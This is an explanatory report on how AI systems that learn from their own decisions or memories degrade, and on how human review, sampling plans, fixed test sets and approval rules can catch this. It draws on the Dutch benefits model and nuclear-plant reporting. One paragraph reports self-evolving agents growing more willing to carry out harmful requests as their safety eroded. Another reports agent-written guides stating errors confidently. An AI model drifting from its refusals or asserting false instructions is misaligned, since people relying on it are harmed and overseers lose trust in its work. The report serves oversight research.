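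One safeguard is to link each rule in an agent's memory to the case it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory. A language model acting as judge attributed 52% of these failures to the agent following something in its memory. The agent failed on 6.5% of the tasks it could normally solve when it had only the rules, and on 4.5% when it could also look up the original case behind a rule. The memory in this experiment never changed, so there was no feedback loop, but the same links would let a human reviewer check where a rule came from.

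### What an automatic test can check

In code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer by running code against a set of tests or comparing a number with the known result. Such checks take little enough effort to apply to every case instead of a sample.

How clean the memory stays depends on how many wrong answers the check lets through. If the agent is right in a share *a* of cases, and the check accepts all the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then:

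share of stored cases that are right = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

If an agent is right 30% of the time, its memory will be 30% correct without any check. A test that lets through 5% of the wrong answers raises that to 90%. A judge that lets through 60% of them raises it to only 42%, about the most that the language model could have achieved in the hospital test.

Developers can test an agent's lessons as well as its answers. In *Live-Evo* (2026), an agent that does badly on a task drafts a new lesson and retries the task with it. It stores the lesson only if the result improves by a statistically significant amount. This tests whether the lesson helps with that task, but not whether it would do harm on other tasks.

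Agents seem to need such a test before they can rely on their own instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written guides, called skills, for 87 professional tasks. On the three systems tested with both expert-written and self-written guides, the experts' guides raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the agents' own guides lowered it by 8 to 12 points, partly because some contained confidently stated errors. The agents wrote each guide only once, so this wasn't a feedback loop, but an agent that stored such guides could start one.

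However, *Skill∞* (2026) reports that automatic optimisation can produce better guides than people do. Its optimised guides had a success rate of 60.7% on these tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-written guides and 42.9% for guides that agents wrote without this optimisation. Human authorship may therefore matter less than whether the guide has been tested.

Automatic tests still depend on human work. For *SkillsBench*, people wrote the instructions for each task, a program checked the answers, and a reference solution had to pass before the task was included. Reviewers spent at least 30 minutes on every submission that passed the automatic checks, and only 87 of the 400 candidate tasks remained. A test that misses a certain kind of mistake will miss it every time, and the mistake will enter the memory as a verified success.

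An agent can also pass every test case while its behaviour changes in ways the test doesn't cover. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience only from harmless tasks but still became more likely to carry out harmful requests, and none returned to its original level of safety. To notice this, someone has to decide what the agent must refuse and keep testing those refusals separately.

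All of these agents were tested in laboratories. The hospital agent used stored records and the driving agent used recorded journeys, so no patient or passenger was at risk. The results don't show how often agents in everyday use fill their memories with their own mistakes. But giving agents stored instructions is already common. Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly shared skills, though they don't say how many of these were written by agents.

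A program could check only part of the plant agent's work. It could confirm that an equipment number exists, that every field is filled in and that the report went to a real department. It couldn't tell whether the leaking seal affects safety, because no stored answer exists until a person makes that judgement. If the plant let the agent store every case that passed the automatic checks, the report on the seal would go into memory with its wrong label.

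## When human reviewers miss the machine's errors

Reviewers often see the system's answer before they give their own. A label that a reviewer merely approves can count as a human decision and stay in the training data even if it is wrong, as happened at Utility D.

The earlier calculation of recall can show how much damage such approvals do. Suppose people review every report, but when the system has missed a safety report, they approve the mistake with probability *c*. The new training labels then contain the share *r* that the system found, plus the missed reports that reviewers corrected:

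*r*(next) = 0.8 × (*r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*))

This is the earlier equation with 1 − *c* in place of *h*, the share of reports that people label. If reviewers approve nine in ten of the system's misses, recall eventually falls to 29%, the same as if people had labelled a random tenth of the reports and left the rest to the system. The plant would pay for ten times as much review for the same recall. Its records would still look reassuring, because if 3% of reports concern safety, the reviewers would agree with the system about 99.8% of the time.

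### What a displayed answer does to a judgement

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews experiments on this bias from medicine and aviation. It distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

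In one of these experiments, a large randomised study in 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points over what they achieved alone, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference made by the explanations was not statistically significant.

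With those figures, the AI stops improving average accuracy once between a fifth and a little over a quarter of its advice is biased. If only 5% were biased, average accuracy would still rise by at least two points, and a hospital that measured only that would call the system a success. But the mistakes clinicians miss would be ones the system made, and they affect the same kinds of patient each time, which makes them easy for a retrained model to learn.

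In another experiment, trainee doctors read ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) using a system that researchers had rigged to give wrong readings. The doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several clinical studies, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one between 6% and 11% of the time after seeing a computer's advice.

One likely reason is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. They may also stop looking for other explanations. Experts are less vulnerable than novices but still make both kinds of mistake, and people seem to be poor judges of their own habits. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert and then did so in a simulator. Asking reviewers whether they check the system's answers is therefore a weak way to find out if they do.

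Explanations have disappointed outside fraud investigation too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, one type of explanation increased people's trust in the system more than the alternatives did, which is useful only when the system is right.

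Nobody trained a new model on people's answers in these experiments, so they provide evidence for only half of the loop. Most research on automation bias also concerns decisions made in seconds or minutes. A plant's reviewers have more time, but Stein argues that slow work brings other risks, because people get used to a reliable system over months and lose the skills needed to check it. He says direct evidence from nuclear reviews is still limited.

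### Rare errors, long shifts and disagreement

AI mistakes are often far more frequent in experiments than in a reviewer's actual work. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians diagnosed 16 written cases, and 11 of them had a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI. The list left out the correct diagnosis in eight cases. A physician who keeps noticing such omissions has good reason to distrust the list, but a reviewer at the plant may see hundreds of correct labels between two wrong ones.

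People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a target among other objects, much as a screener searches an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

There is some logic to this. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, of either kind, should report an error only if:

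P(what they see, given an error) / P(what they see, given no error) > (1 − *p*) / *p*

Here *p* is the share of cases that contain an error. If *p* is 50%, the evidence only has to favour an error slightly for the reviewer to question the case. If *p* is 1%, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely with an error as without one, so the reviewer lets doubtful cases through. The rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but at the plant they aren't. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then even when *p* is 1%, the reviewer should question every case where the evidence favours an error.

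Reactor inspection is an extreme example. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes analysts who look for cracks around 60 to 80 small openings in a reactor's steel lid. Signs of a possible crack take up about a quarter of an inch in four miles of ultrasound data, or roughly one part in a million. Each opening takes about 90 minutes to examine, and analysts work in shifts around the clock. An EPRI specialist says it matters whether an analyst is at the start or end of a shift, though he gives no measurements.

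At the Ringhals plant in Sweden, an AI system screened these data first. The analysts didn't trust it and initially rechecked everything. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and during the plant's next outage they relied on it from the start. They may well have been right, because the system had found every flaw in a blind test, but a few days of rechecking could have provided little evidence. If the data contained two flaws and the system missed 10% of flaws, it would still have an 81% chance of finding both. The system does not create a feedback loop, because the developers freeze the model once it has passed its test.

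Disagreement among experts makes it harder for any of them to overrule a machine. EPRI estimates that people get more than 25% of trend codes wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time and the system 95% of the time, independently, and that they never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the system is right in 83% of cases, the reviewer in 13%, and neither in the rest. A reviewer who notices this will sensibly learn to defer, and the accuracy of the final codes will rise from 75% to 95%. But the records will no longer include the reviewer's correct objections, which were the only evidence of the system's mistakes available for training the next model.

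### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims officials would check by hand. Officials decided every case the model selected, but the office hid the model's scores from them. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the responsible minister, explains how the system worked.

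Every month the model gave each new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The score depended on dozens of indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. A claim also scored higher if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to review. Payment of a new claim or a requested increase had to wait until they finished.

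The officials did not know a claim's score or why it had been selected. They checked the claim against the law and asked for documents if something looked wrong. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), they applied the law strictly. They could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand past payments back if some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Officials reviewed about 79,000 people this way between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

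The model was part of a larger scandal in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that using nationality as an indicator was discriminatory, and also unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. Amnesty also objected that the model was a black box that changed itself through experience, and called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that affect people's rights.

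The primary documents confirm that the model learned from past decisions. Its first examples of correct and incorrect claims came mainly from older manual checks. The office later added claims that the model had selected and officials had decided. Officials also assessed some randomly chosen claims, presumably to provide more examples. According to a second letter, published that December by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the model repeatedly recalculated which indicators and cut-off values worked best as new examples arrived. This was a feedback loop because the model's selections influenced which claims it later learned from.

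It is much less clear whether errors grew inside the loop. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no documentation of any training before March 2016. The first letter from the Ministerie van Financiën doesn't give the share of training examples that were randomly selected claims, or describe any weighting to correct for how the others were selected.

Wrong labels could have entered the training data. Officials sometimes cut a benefit by mistake because the applicant's documents had not arrived or the office had not recorded them properly. Those claims probably went back to the model as examples of incorrect claims. Amnesty International adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fault with claims.

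Hiding the score would not have prevented a more subtle problem. Suppose that 10% of claims contain errors, whatever the applicant's nationality. Officials judge random claims correctly. They are harsher with claims they know somebody has selected for checking, and mark 30% of those as incorrect. They treat Dutch and non-Dutch applicants exactly alike. With invented numbers, the training data could look like this:

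| | Selected by the model | Chosen at random | All training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims by non-Dutch applicants | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Marked incorrect | 150 | 10 | 160 (27%) |
| Claims by Dutch applicants | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Marked incorrect | 150 | 90 | 240 (17%) |

The next model would learn that non-Dutch applicants make more errors and would select more of them. The difference comes entirely from the first model's choices and the officials' suspicion of the claims it chose. If officials had judged both kinds of claim by the same standard, the last column would show 10% for each group.

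Evidence also suggests that the real loop corrected itself to some extent. The nationality indicator counted for less each year because the model received more and more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. The ministry suggests that clearer information for applicants may have helped. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, when it had little or no predictive value left. But the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long they have lived in the Netherlands. The ministry acknowledged in 2022 that this indicator was linked to nationality, so it may have partly replaced the nationality indicator in the model's predictions.

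The ministry itself concluded that it could not rule out bias in how the model worked. The office had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results, but had not thought enough about the overall pattern of people the model selected. Although a person made the decision in every case, the office noticed the pattern only at the end of 2019.

Some staff did see the scores. By 2022 the ministry had found that, contrary to what it had told parliament, a screening team added the scores to its assessments of possible fraud and could pass them on to investigators. The investigators may have treated a high score as evidence.

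In 2020 the office began to develop a replacement model that did not reuse the old examples or learn weights from decided claims. In its first trial, on 500 rent-benefit claims, officials knew why the model had selected each claim and told the applicant the reason. This meets part of Amnesty's objection, because people can't defend themselves against a suspicion that nobody will explain. But it also brings back the risk of anchoring, since an official who knows the suspected error will look for it first.

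### Keeping the reviewer's answer independent

One way to get both benefits is to let reviewers record an answer before they see the system's answer or its reasons. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and made decisions before and after receiving AI advice. Stein reports on what appears to be the same trial, in which accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for the other. Committing to an answer evidently didn't stop physicians from using good advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice.

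These figures also bear on which answer to store for training. The first answers contained more mistakes than the second, but these mistakes did not come from the AI, whereas some of the second answers may have been copied from it. The work of Das and colleagues on relabelling suggests that such mistakes do less harm in training if they are random. An operator who wants to avoid a loop should probably use the second answer to treat the patient and the first to train the model. Either way, the reviewer has to do the full work, so the method suits a sample of cases better than all of them.

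Blind review goes further by never showing reviewers the system's answer. The Dutch example suggests that reviewers also shouldn't know how a case reached them. If the office had mixed randomly selected claims into the same queue, officials couldn't have applied two standards. EPRI's single-blind sampling at nuclear plants uses this principle. Blinding has limits, because officials could still see an applicant's nationality and might have shared the assumptions of whoever built the model.

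Airports use planted errors to keep screeners alert. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. The best argument for this comes from later experiments on rare targets, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007). Several attempts to make volunteers more willing to report a target failed, but short practice periods with many targets and full feedback worked, and the improvement lasted into periods when targets were rare. Stein similarly reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them about failures.

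Planting errors in the review queue can show how much reviewers miss. Suppose the queue contains 50 planted wrong labels and reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also catch 21 real errors, there were probably about 30 real errors in all. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of mistake they haven't thought of. Every planted label must be deleted before retraining. Otherwise the 15 that reviewers approved would enter the training data as human decisions.

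A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two work independently. If each misses 40% of the system's errors, both will miss only 16%. But if both can see the system's answer, and both accept it without checking in the same half of the cases, 58% of the errors get through, compared with 40% for one reviewer who always checks. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that somebody else has checked.

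Having two reviewers can also help show which labels to trust. On a yes-or-no question where each is right 75% of the time, they will agree in 62.5% of cases, and 90% of the answers they agree on will be right. The plant could train on the answers they agree on and send the other cases to a third person. This again requires that the two reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes.

The experiments Stein reviews also suggest that people make fewer errors of both kinds when they feel personally accountable for mistakes, and that having to comply with a procedure doesn't have the same effect. Clicking "approve" on a list of 200 reports is closer to complying with a procedure.

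### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require a person to supervise government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because they offer a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, before they use it.

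The Dutch case supports him. The ministry could correctly say that officials, never the model, decided who had a right to a benefit, but that did little to help the people whose benefits those officials stopped. Stein makes a similar point about two incidents in Iraq in 2003, in which Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. The crews' training had not put enough emphasis on checking the system's classifications independently, so the human oversight was largely nominal.

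However, people with accurate AI advice did better than people alone in several of the experiments above, and the neurosurgeons and chest-pain physicians improved considerably. People also made fewer errors when their training included deliberate system failures and when they were held personally accountable. The evidence therefore shows that review can help, but that the result depends on how good the system is and how an organisation sets up the review. A rule that only requires a human to be present guarantees neither. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this reply. The disagreement is about what an agency should do while it has no evidence, and there his position seems stronger, because only the agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

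A statement by Amnesty International (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. In it, Amnesty researcher Alexander Laufer argues that no risk-profiling algorithm can be objective, because data about people never are, and that "there is no technical way to fix societal issues". Better review could not answer this objection, even if it removed every wrong label. It could show how often officials wrongly stop a benefit, but not whether a government should rank families by suspicion at all.

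An agency that does go ahead could follow Ringhals's example to get the evidence Green asks for. Before the analysts could use the AI system in a real inspection, they had to pass a blind test with it on metal samples containing known flaws. A benefits office has no such samples, but it could ask several experienced officials to decide a few hundred old claims independently and settle their disagreements, then test both its model and its reviewers on those claims.

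## Setting up the review: sample size, authority and legal duties

Reviewers can only find errors in the cases they receive. Suppose a nuclear plant's system decides 4,000 reports a year by itself, as Utility G's did. If the plant sends reviewers a random 5%, the lowest long-term rate EPRI recommends, they will see 200 reports a year. Assume for now that they never make a mistake.

### What a clean sample shows

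If the reviewers find no errors in the 200 reports, the system may still be making some. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a rule for this situation. They wrote it for surgeons who had never seen a certain complication and might conclude that it didn't happen. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is:

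highest plausible rate = 3 / *n*

For 200 reports the limit is 1.5%, or 60 wrong decisions a year. A 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing each wrong decision, so the chance that it misses all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A 10% sample halves the limit to 0.75%, or 30 wrong decisions. People would have to check more than half of all the reports to be equally sure that fewer than four decisions were wrong.

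The limit also rises quickly once reviewers find errors. If they find one among the 200 reports, the number of wrong decisions in the year could be as high as about 94.

At a small plant, a percentage sample may contain too few reports. If a system decides 400 reports a year, a 5% sample contains only 20, and finding no errors in them is still consistent with an error rate as high as 14%. Frequent retraining also shrinks the sample available for each model. A plant that retrains every quarter checks only 50 reports before the next model learns from that quarter's records, and finding no errors in those 50 is consistent with an error rate as high as about 6%. The plant can combine the four quarters only if the system's error rate stayed the same, which is doubtful when the model changed three times.

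### Sampling serious and unusual cases more heavily

If 2% of the 4,000 reports are serious, there are 80 of them, and the sample contains about four. A system that misses half of all serious reports would still classify all four correctly about 6% of the time, so even a perfect result on the sample gives very little information about recall. If the system misses 16 of the 80, the sample has a 44% chance of including none of those 16.

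The plant can't simply sample the serious reports, because the ones it most needs to find are those the system has filed as harmless. But it can sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as reports about safety equipment, reports about unfamiliar equipment and reports that scored close to the threshold. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 reports are of these kinds and contain 12 of the 16 misses:

| | Reports | Misses | Checked in an even 5% sample | Checked in a targeted sample |
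|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk kinds | 400 | 12 | 20 | 100 |
| All others | 3,600 | 4 | 180 | 100 |
| Misses the reviewers can expect to find | | | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The reviewers still check 200 reports, but the chance that they find no misses falls from 44% to 3%. To estimate the total number of misses, the plant has to weight the results, as Stripe did with its released payments. Each higher-risk report in the sample counts four times, and each of the others counts 36 times.

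The second group still needs its 100 checks, because the plant may be wrong about where the misses are. If most of the misses are among the other 3,600 reports, the targeted sample is worse than the even one. For very rare kinds of report, a fixed number of checks makes more sense than a percentage. If a new type of pump produces 20 reports a year, a 5% sample has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and checking all 20 takes little work.

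### What reviewers' own mistakes do to the estimate

EPRI estimates that people get 1% to 2% of the most important fields wrong. That sounds small, but a good system may make even fewer mistakes. If the answer is yes or no, and the system and the reviewers make mistakes independently, they will disagree in this share of cases:

disagreement = *e* × (1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *e*) × *ρ*

Here *e* is the system's error rate and *ρ* (rho) is the reviewers'.

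| System's true error rate | Disagreement if reviewers are wrong 1% of the time | Disagreement if reviewers are wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

A plant that counts every disagreement as a system error would find two to four "errors" in 200 reports even if the system were perfect. It could subtract the reviewers' error rate, but nobody knows that rate exactly. If reviewers disagree with the system in 3% of cases, the system's error rate could be 1% or 2%, even before allowing for chance.

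Reviewer errors distort the recall estimate even more. Of the 200 sampled reports, 196 are harmless and four are serious. Reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time will mark about four of the harmless reports as serious, so a perfect system would appear to have found only about half of the serious reports.

Managers should therefore be suspicious if reviewers agree with the system on all 200 reports. Even if the system were perfect, reviewers who work independently and are wrong 2% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of agreeing with it on every report. Complete agreement more likely means that they could see the system's answers and went along with them.

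The remedy takes little work because there are so few disagreements. The plant can send the disputed reports to one or two other experts without telling them which answer came from the system. Including some undisputed reports would keep the experts from knowing which cases are disputed, and could also reveal cases where the reviewer and the system made the same mistake.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

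A fixed 5% sample measures errors but hardly reduces them, since 95% of the wrong decisions go through. Factories faced the same problem with goods on a conveyor belt. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan that makes the amount of checking depend on what inspectors find. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the plan and its later variants. Adapted to the plant, it works like this:

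1. People review every report that the system could decide alone until they have found *i* correct decisions in a row.
2. They then review only a random fraction *f* of these reports.
3. As soon as they find an error in the sample, they go back to reviewing everything.

Reviewers correct every error they find. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls *i* the clearing number. If a share *p* of the system's decisions is wrong, the expected lengths of the two phases are:

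reports in a full-review phase = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)ⁱ)

reports in a sampling phase = 1 / (*f* × *p*)

From these, Dodge derived the share of reports that people review in the long run:

share reviewed = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)ⁱ)

Suppose the plant sets *i* at 100 and *f* at 5%, and the system is wrong 2.5% of the time. A full-review phase lasts for 463 reports on average. In the sampling phase that follows, another 800 reports arrive, of which people review 40. Overall they review 503 out of 1,263 reports, or 40%. Other error rates give:

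| Wrong decisions by the system | Share of reports people review | Errors left with Dodge's plan | Errors left with a fixed 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.46% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% | 0.95% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.50% | 2.38% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% | 4.75% |
| 10% | almost 100% | under 0.01% | 9.50% |

The remaining errors never exceed about 1.5%, however bad the system gets, because a bad system hardly ever produces 100 correct decisions in a row. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. A good system moves to light checking, and no manager has to decide when to check more.

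That guarantee depends on a constant error rate and independent errors, and a feedback loop breaks both assumptions. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without a stable process, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

limit without stability = (1/*f* − 1) / (1/*f* + *i*)

With the plant's settings, it comes to 15.8% instead of 1.5%. This is very pessimistic. Hryniewicz reports that another statistician showed it describes a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outwit the inspector, for instance by making errors only during the sampling phase. A more realistic model assumes that a process works well and then suddenly gets worse.

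A faulty retraining can cause such a jump. During the sampling phase, people review one in 20 wrong decisions, so on average 19 get through before they find the first. The plant could avoid much of this by returning to full review whenever it installs a new model. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting the first 100 reports all right. About 16 of the 4,000 automatable reports a year arrive each working day, so reviewing 100 would take just over six working days if the model made no mistakes.

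Dodge's plan also makes staffing hard to plan, because a single error brings back full review. Hryniewicz calls this its weakest point. In a 1951 variant, reviewers return to full review only if they find a second error within the next *k* sampled cases, where *k* usually equals *i*. Another version adds a check of the four cases right after the first error, in case the process has suddenly got worse. Multi-level plans reduce the sampling rate further as the record of good decisions grows.

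If reviewers wrongly object to 2% of correct decisions, the plan will treat a perfect system like one that is wrong 2% of the time, and people will review 28% of its reports instead of 5%. The plant should therefore settle each disagreement before counting it as an error. *Development, evaluation, and selection of a dodge continuous sampling plan* examines the related case in which inspectors don't correct every defect properly.

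Dodge's plan comes from manufacturing, and applying it to an AI system's decisions is a suggestion, not an established practice. Unlike a conveyor belt, an AI system that retrains on its own decisions can learn from the errors that reviewers miss, so the plant still has to keep unreviewed records out of the training data.

### Who may approve a retrained model

Someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for a new model to go into use. The obvious candidates are the process owner, a separate quality-assurance group and the developers. Each has something the others lack:

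| Who approves | Main strength | Main conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process owner | Knows what the labels mean and answers for the results | Gains from the labour that automation saves |
| Quality-assurance group | Has no stake in whether the model goes into use | May know too little about the work or lack the power to stop it |
| Developers | Know the data and how the model can fail | Judge their own work |

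The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) recommended that the people who validate a bank's model should generally not be its developers or users, and should have no stake in the result. It also called for banks to review each model at least once a year.

The full text of that guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2024), also adopted, explains why users alone are not enough to check a model. They are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own performance or pay. They may also assume a model is sound because its results look good for the bank. At the nuclear plant, a process owner would have little reason to question a fall in serious reports, since it means less work and a better safety record.

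The guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks. This is sensible, because an outsider might not know that an export script had stopped filtering out automated records. The developers might not notice either, but they can explain how the filter is supposed to work.

Independent reviewers are of little use without authority. The 2011 guidance gave control staff the authority to restrict the use of models. It also suggested judging validators' influence by whether their findings had led banks to change models. If a quality group has approved every model for five years, the models may have been excellent, or the group may have had no influence.

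The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 version. It keeps "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing to bring about changes. It still mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but it makes the quality of a validation depend on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank is organised. It also lets the timing vary with the model. Validation generally comes before first use, though a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it limits or closely monitors the model.

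The new guidance is also explicitly not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank has to decide for itself how to control an agent with a memory. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans to request information on banks' use of these systems.

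Independent validators can still miss a feedback loop. Under the 2011 guidance, they were expected to check whether the training data represented the bank's portfolio or market conditions, and to compare the model's forecasts with what happened. But a lender's portfolio contains only applicants it accepted, so a model could pass both checks and still refuse applicants who would have repaid. To catch this, validators need to ask how the model's own decisions shaped the data.

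A plant or hospital would probably do best to divide the decision among three groups. The developers propose a new model and supply the evidence. The process owner decides whether the model suits the work. The quality group sets the sampling rate, keeps the test cases and can block the release or stop the system later. This division would fill the gaps in EPRI's table of responsibilities. The case for it rests on incentives and the experience of bank supervisors, not on a study comparing organisations with and without a separate group.

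A small organisation may not have three separate groups, but it could ask staff from another department or site to check the results. According to the 2011 banking guidance, reviewers show their independence through what they do and achieve, and separate reporting lines are only one way to support it.

An operator that buys its model may have less control over it. Davis and colleagues note that some licences forbid hospitals to retrain or recalibrate a vendor's model, and poor documentation can make updating harder. A hospital under such a licence can measure a decline in the model's performance but cannot repair it. Before signing, it should make sure the contract at least lets it refuse an update, keep using an earlier version and switch the model off.

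### Testing a new model on fixed cases

In the earlier calculation, each new model seemed to have 80% recall because engineers tested it on labels that contained its predecessor's mistakes. The plant can prevent this by testing every model on the same human-labelled cases and never using those cases for training.

Suppose it keeps 300 serious reports from before automation and 300 harmless ones. Two experts label each report without seeing any model's answer, and a third settles their disagreements. If people label no new reports, the successive models will find about:

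| | Recall on stored records | Serious reports found in the fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1st model | 80% | 240 of 300 |
| 2nd model | 80% | 192 of 300 |
| 3rd model | 80% | 154 of 300 |

The second model would fail immediately. A plant that receives 10,000 reports a year, 2% of them serious, needs a year and a half of old reports to collect the 300 serious ones. The plant should set these aside before it automates anything, because serious reports that people have classified independently will be harder to find afterwards.

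Small changes are also easier to detect when both models classify the same cases. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 20 of the serious reports, and the old one is right on 15 of them. The new model's recall is 3.3 percentage points lower, but if the models were equally good, the new one would be right on five or fewer of those 20 reports only about 2% of the time.

The plant should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. It might require that a new model find at least as many serious reports as the current one, with separate minimums for important types of equipment. It should also compare the new model with the first one it approved. If each release is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten releases can all pass and still lose ten points in total.

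A fixed test gradually loses its value. Developers who see the results after every attempt will start to choose models that suit those 600 reports, a form of overfitting. The quality group can limit this by reporting only a pass or a fail. The reports also go out of date when procedures change, and they don't cover new equipment. The plant can add recent reports from the manual sample each year, relabel old ones where the rules have changed, and keep the rest for comparison.

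The next step is to run the new model alongside the old one without letting the new one decide anything. The FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance recommended testing both the original and the adjusted model against actual outcomes before replacing the original. The plant has no such outcomes, so it could instead have people review the reports on which the models disagree.

Other operators need different fixed cases. A payment company can use released payments whose outcomes it knows. A hospital needs patients unaffected by alerts, which in practice means old records or a holdout group. A police force may be unable to build a reliable test, because its old records depend on where officers went.

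### Going back to an earlier model

Some faults will appear only after release, so the plant should keep the previous model ready to use, with its threshold and settings, and decide in advance who can order a return to it. The quality group should be able to stop the system without the process owner's consent, because the unit that would have to do the extra work usually benefits from a delay.

Restoring the old model does not remove the records that the faulty one created. Suppose the plant releases a model in January, retrains it in April and discovers in June that the January model was misfiling valve reports. If the April training data included the faulty labels, the plant has to return to the model from before January. It also has to find every decision that the later models made alone, have people check the valve reports among them, and mark the wrong labels so that nobody uses them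 to train the next model.

This is possible only if each automated record shows which version of the model made the decision, as EPRI recommends. The plant also needs a list of the records used to train each model, so that it can trace a bad label to every model that learned from it.

The older model may have become outdated in the meantime. If so, the plant will have to send the reports to people until it has a better model. A committee that already screens 64 reports a day could probably handle another 16 a day for a while.

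Staff need to know about these changes. Davis and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner after each update and invites users to report concerns. They also note that users may spot a failing tool before any monitoring does.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The creditworthiness category excludes software for detecting financial fraud. The Act would therefore treat a lender's credit model and a payment company's fraud model differently, even though selective labels can affect both.

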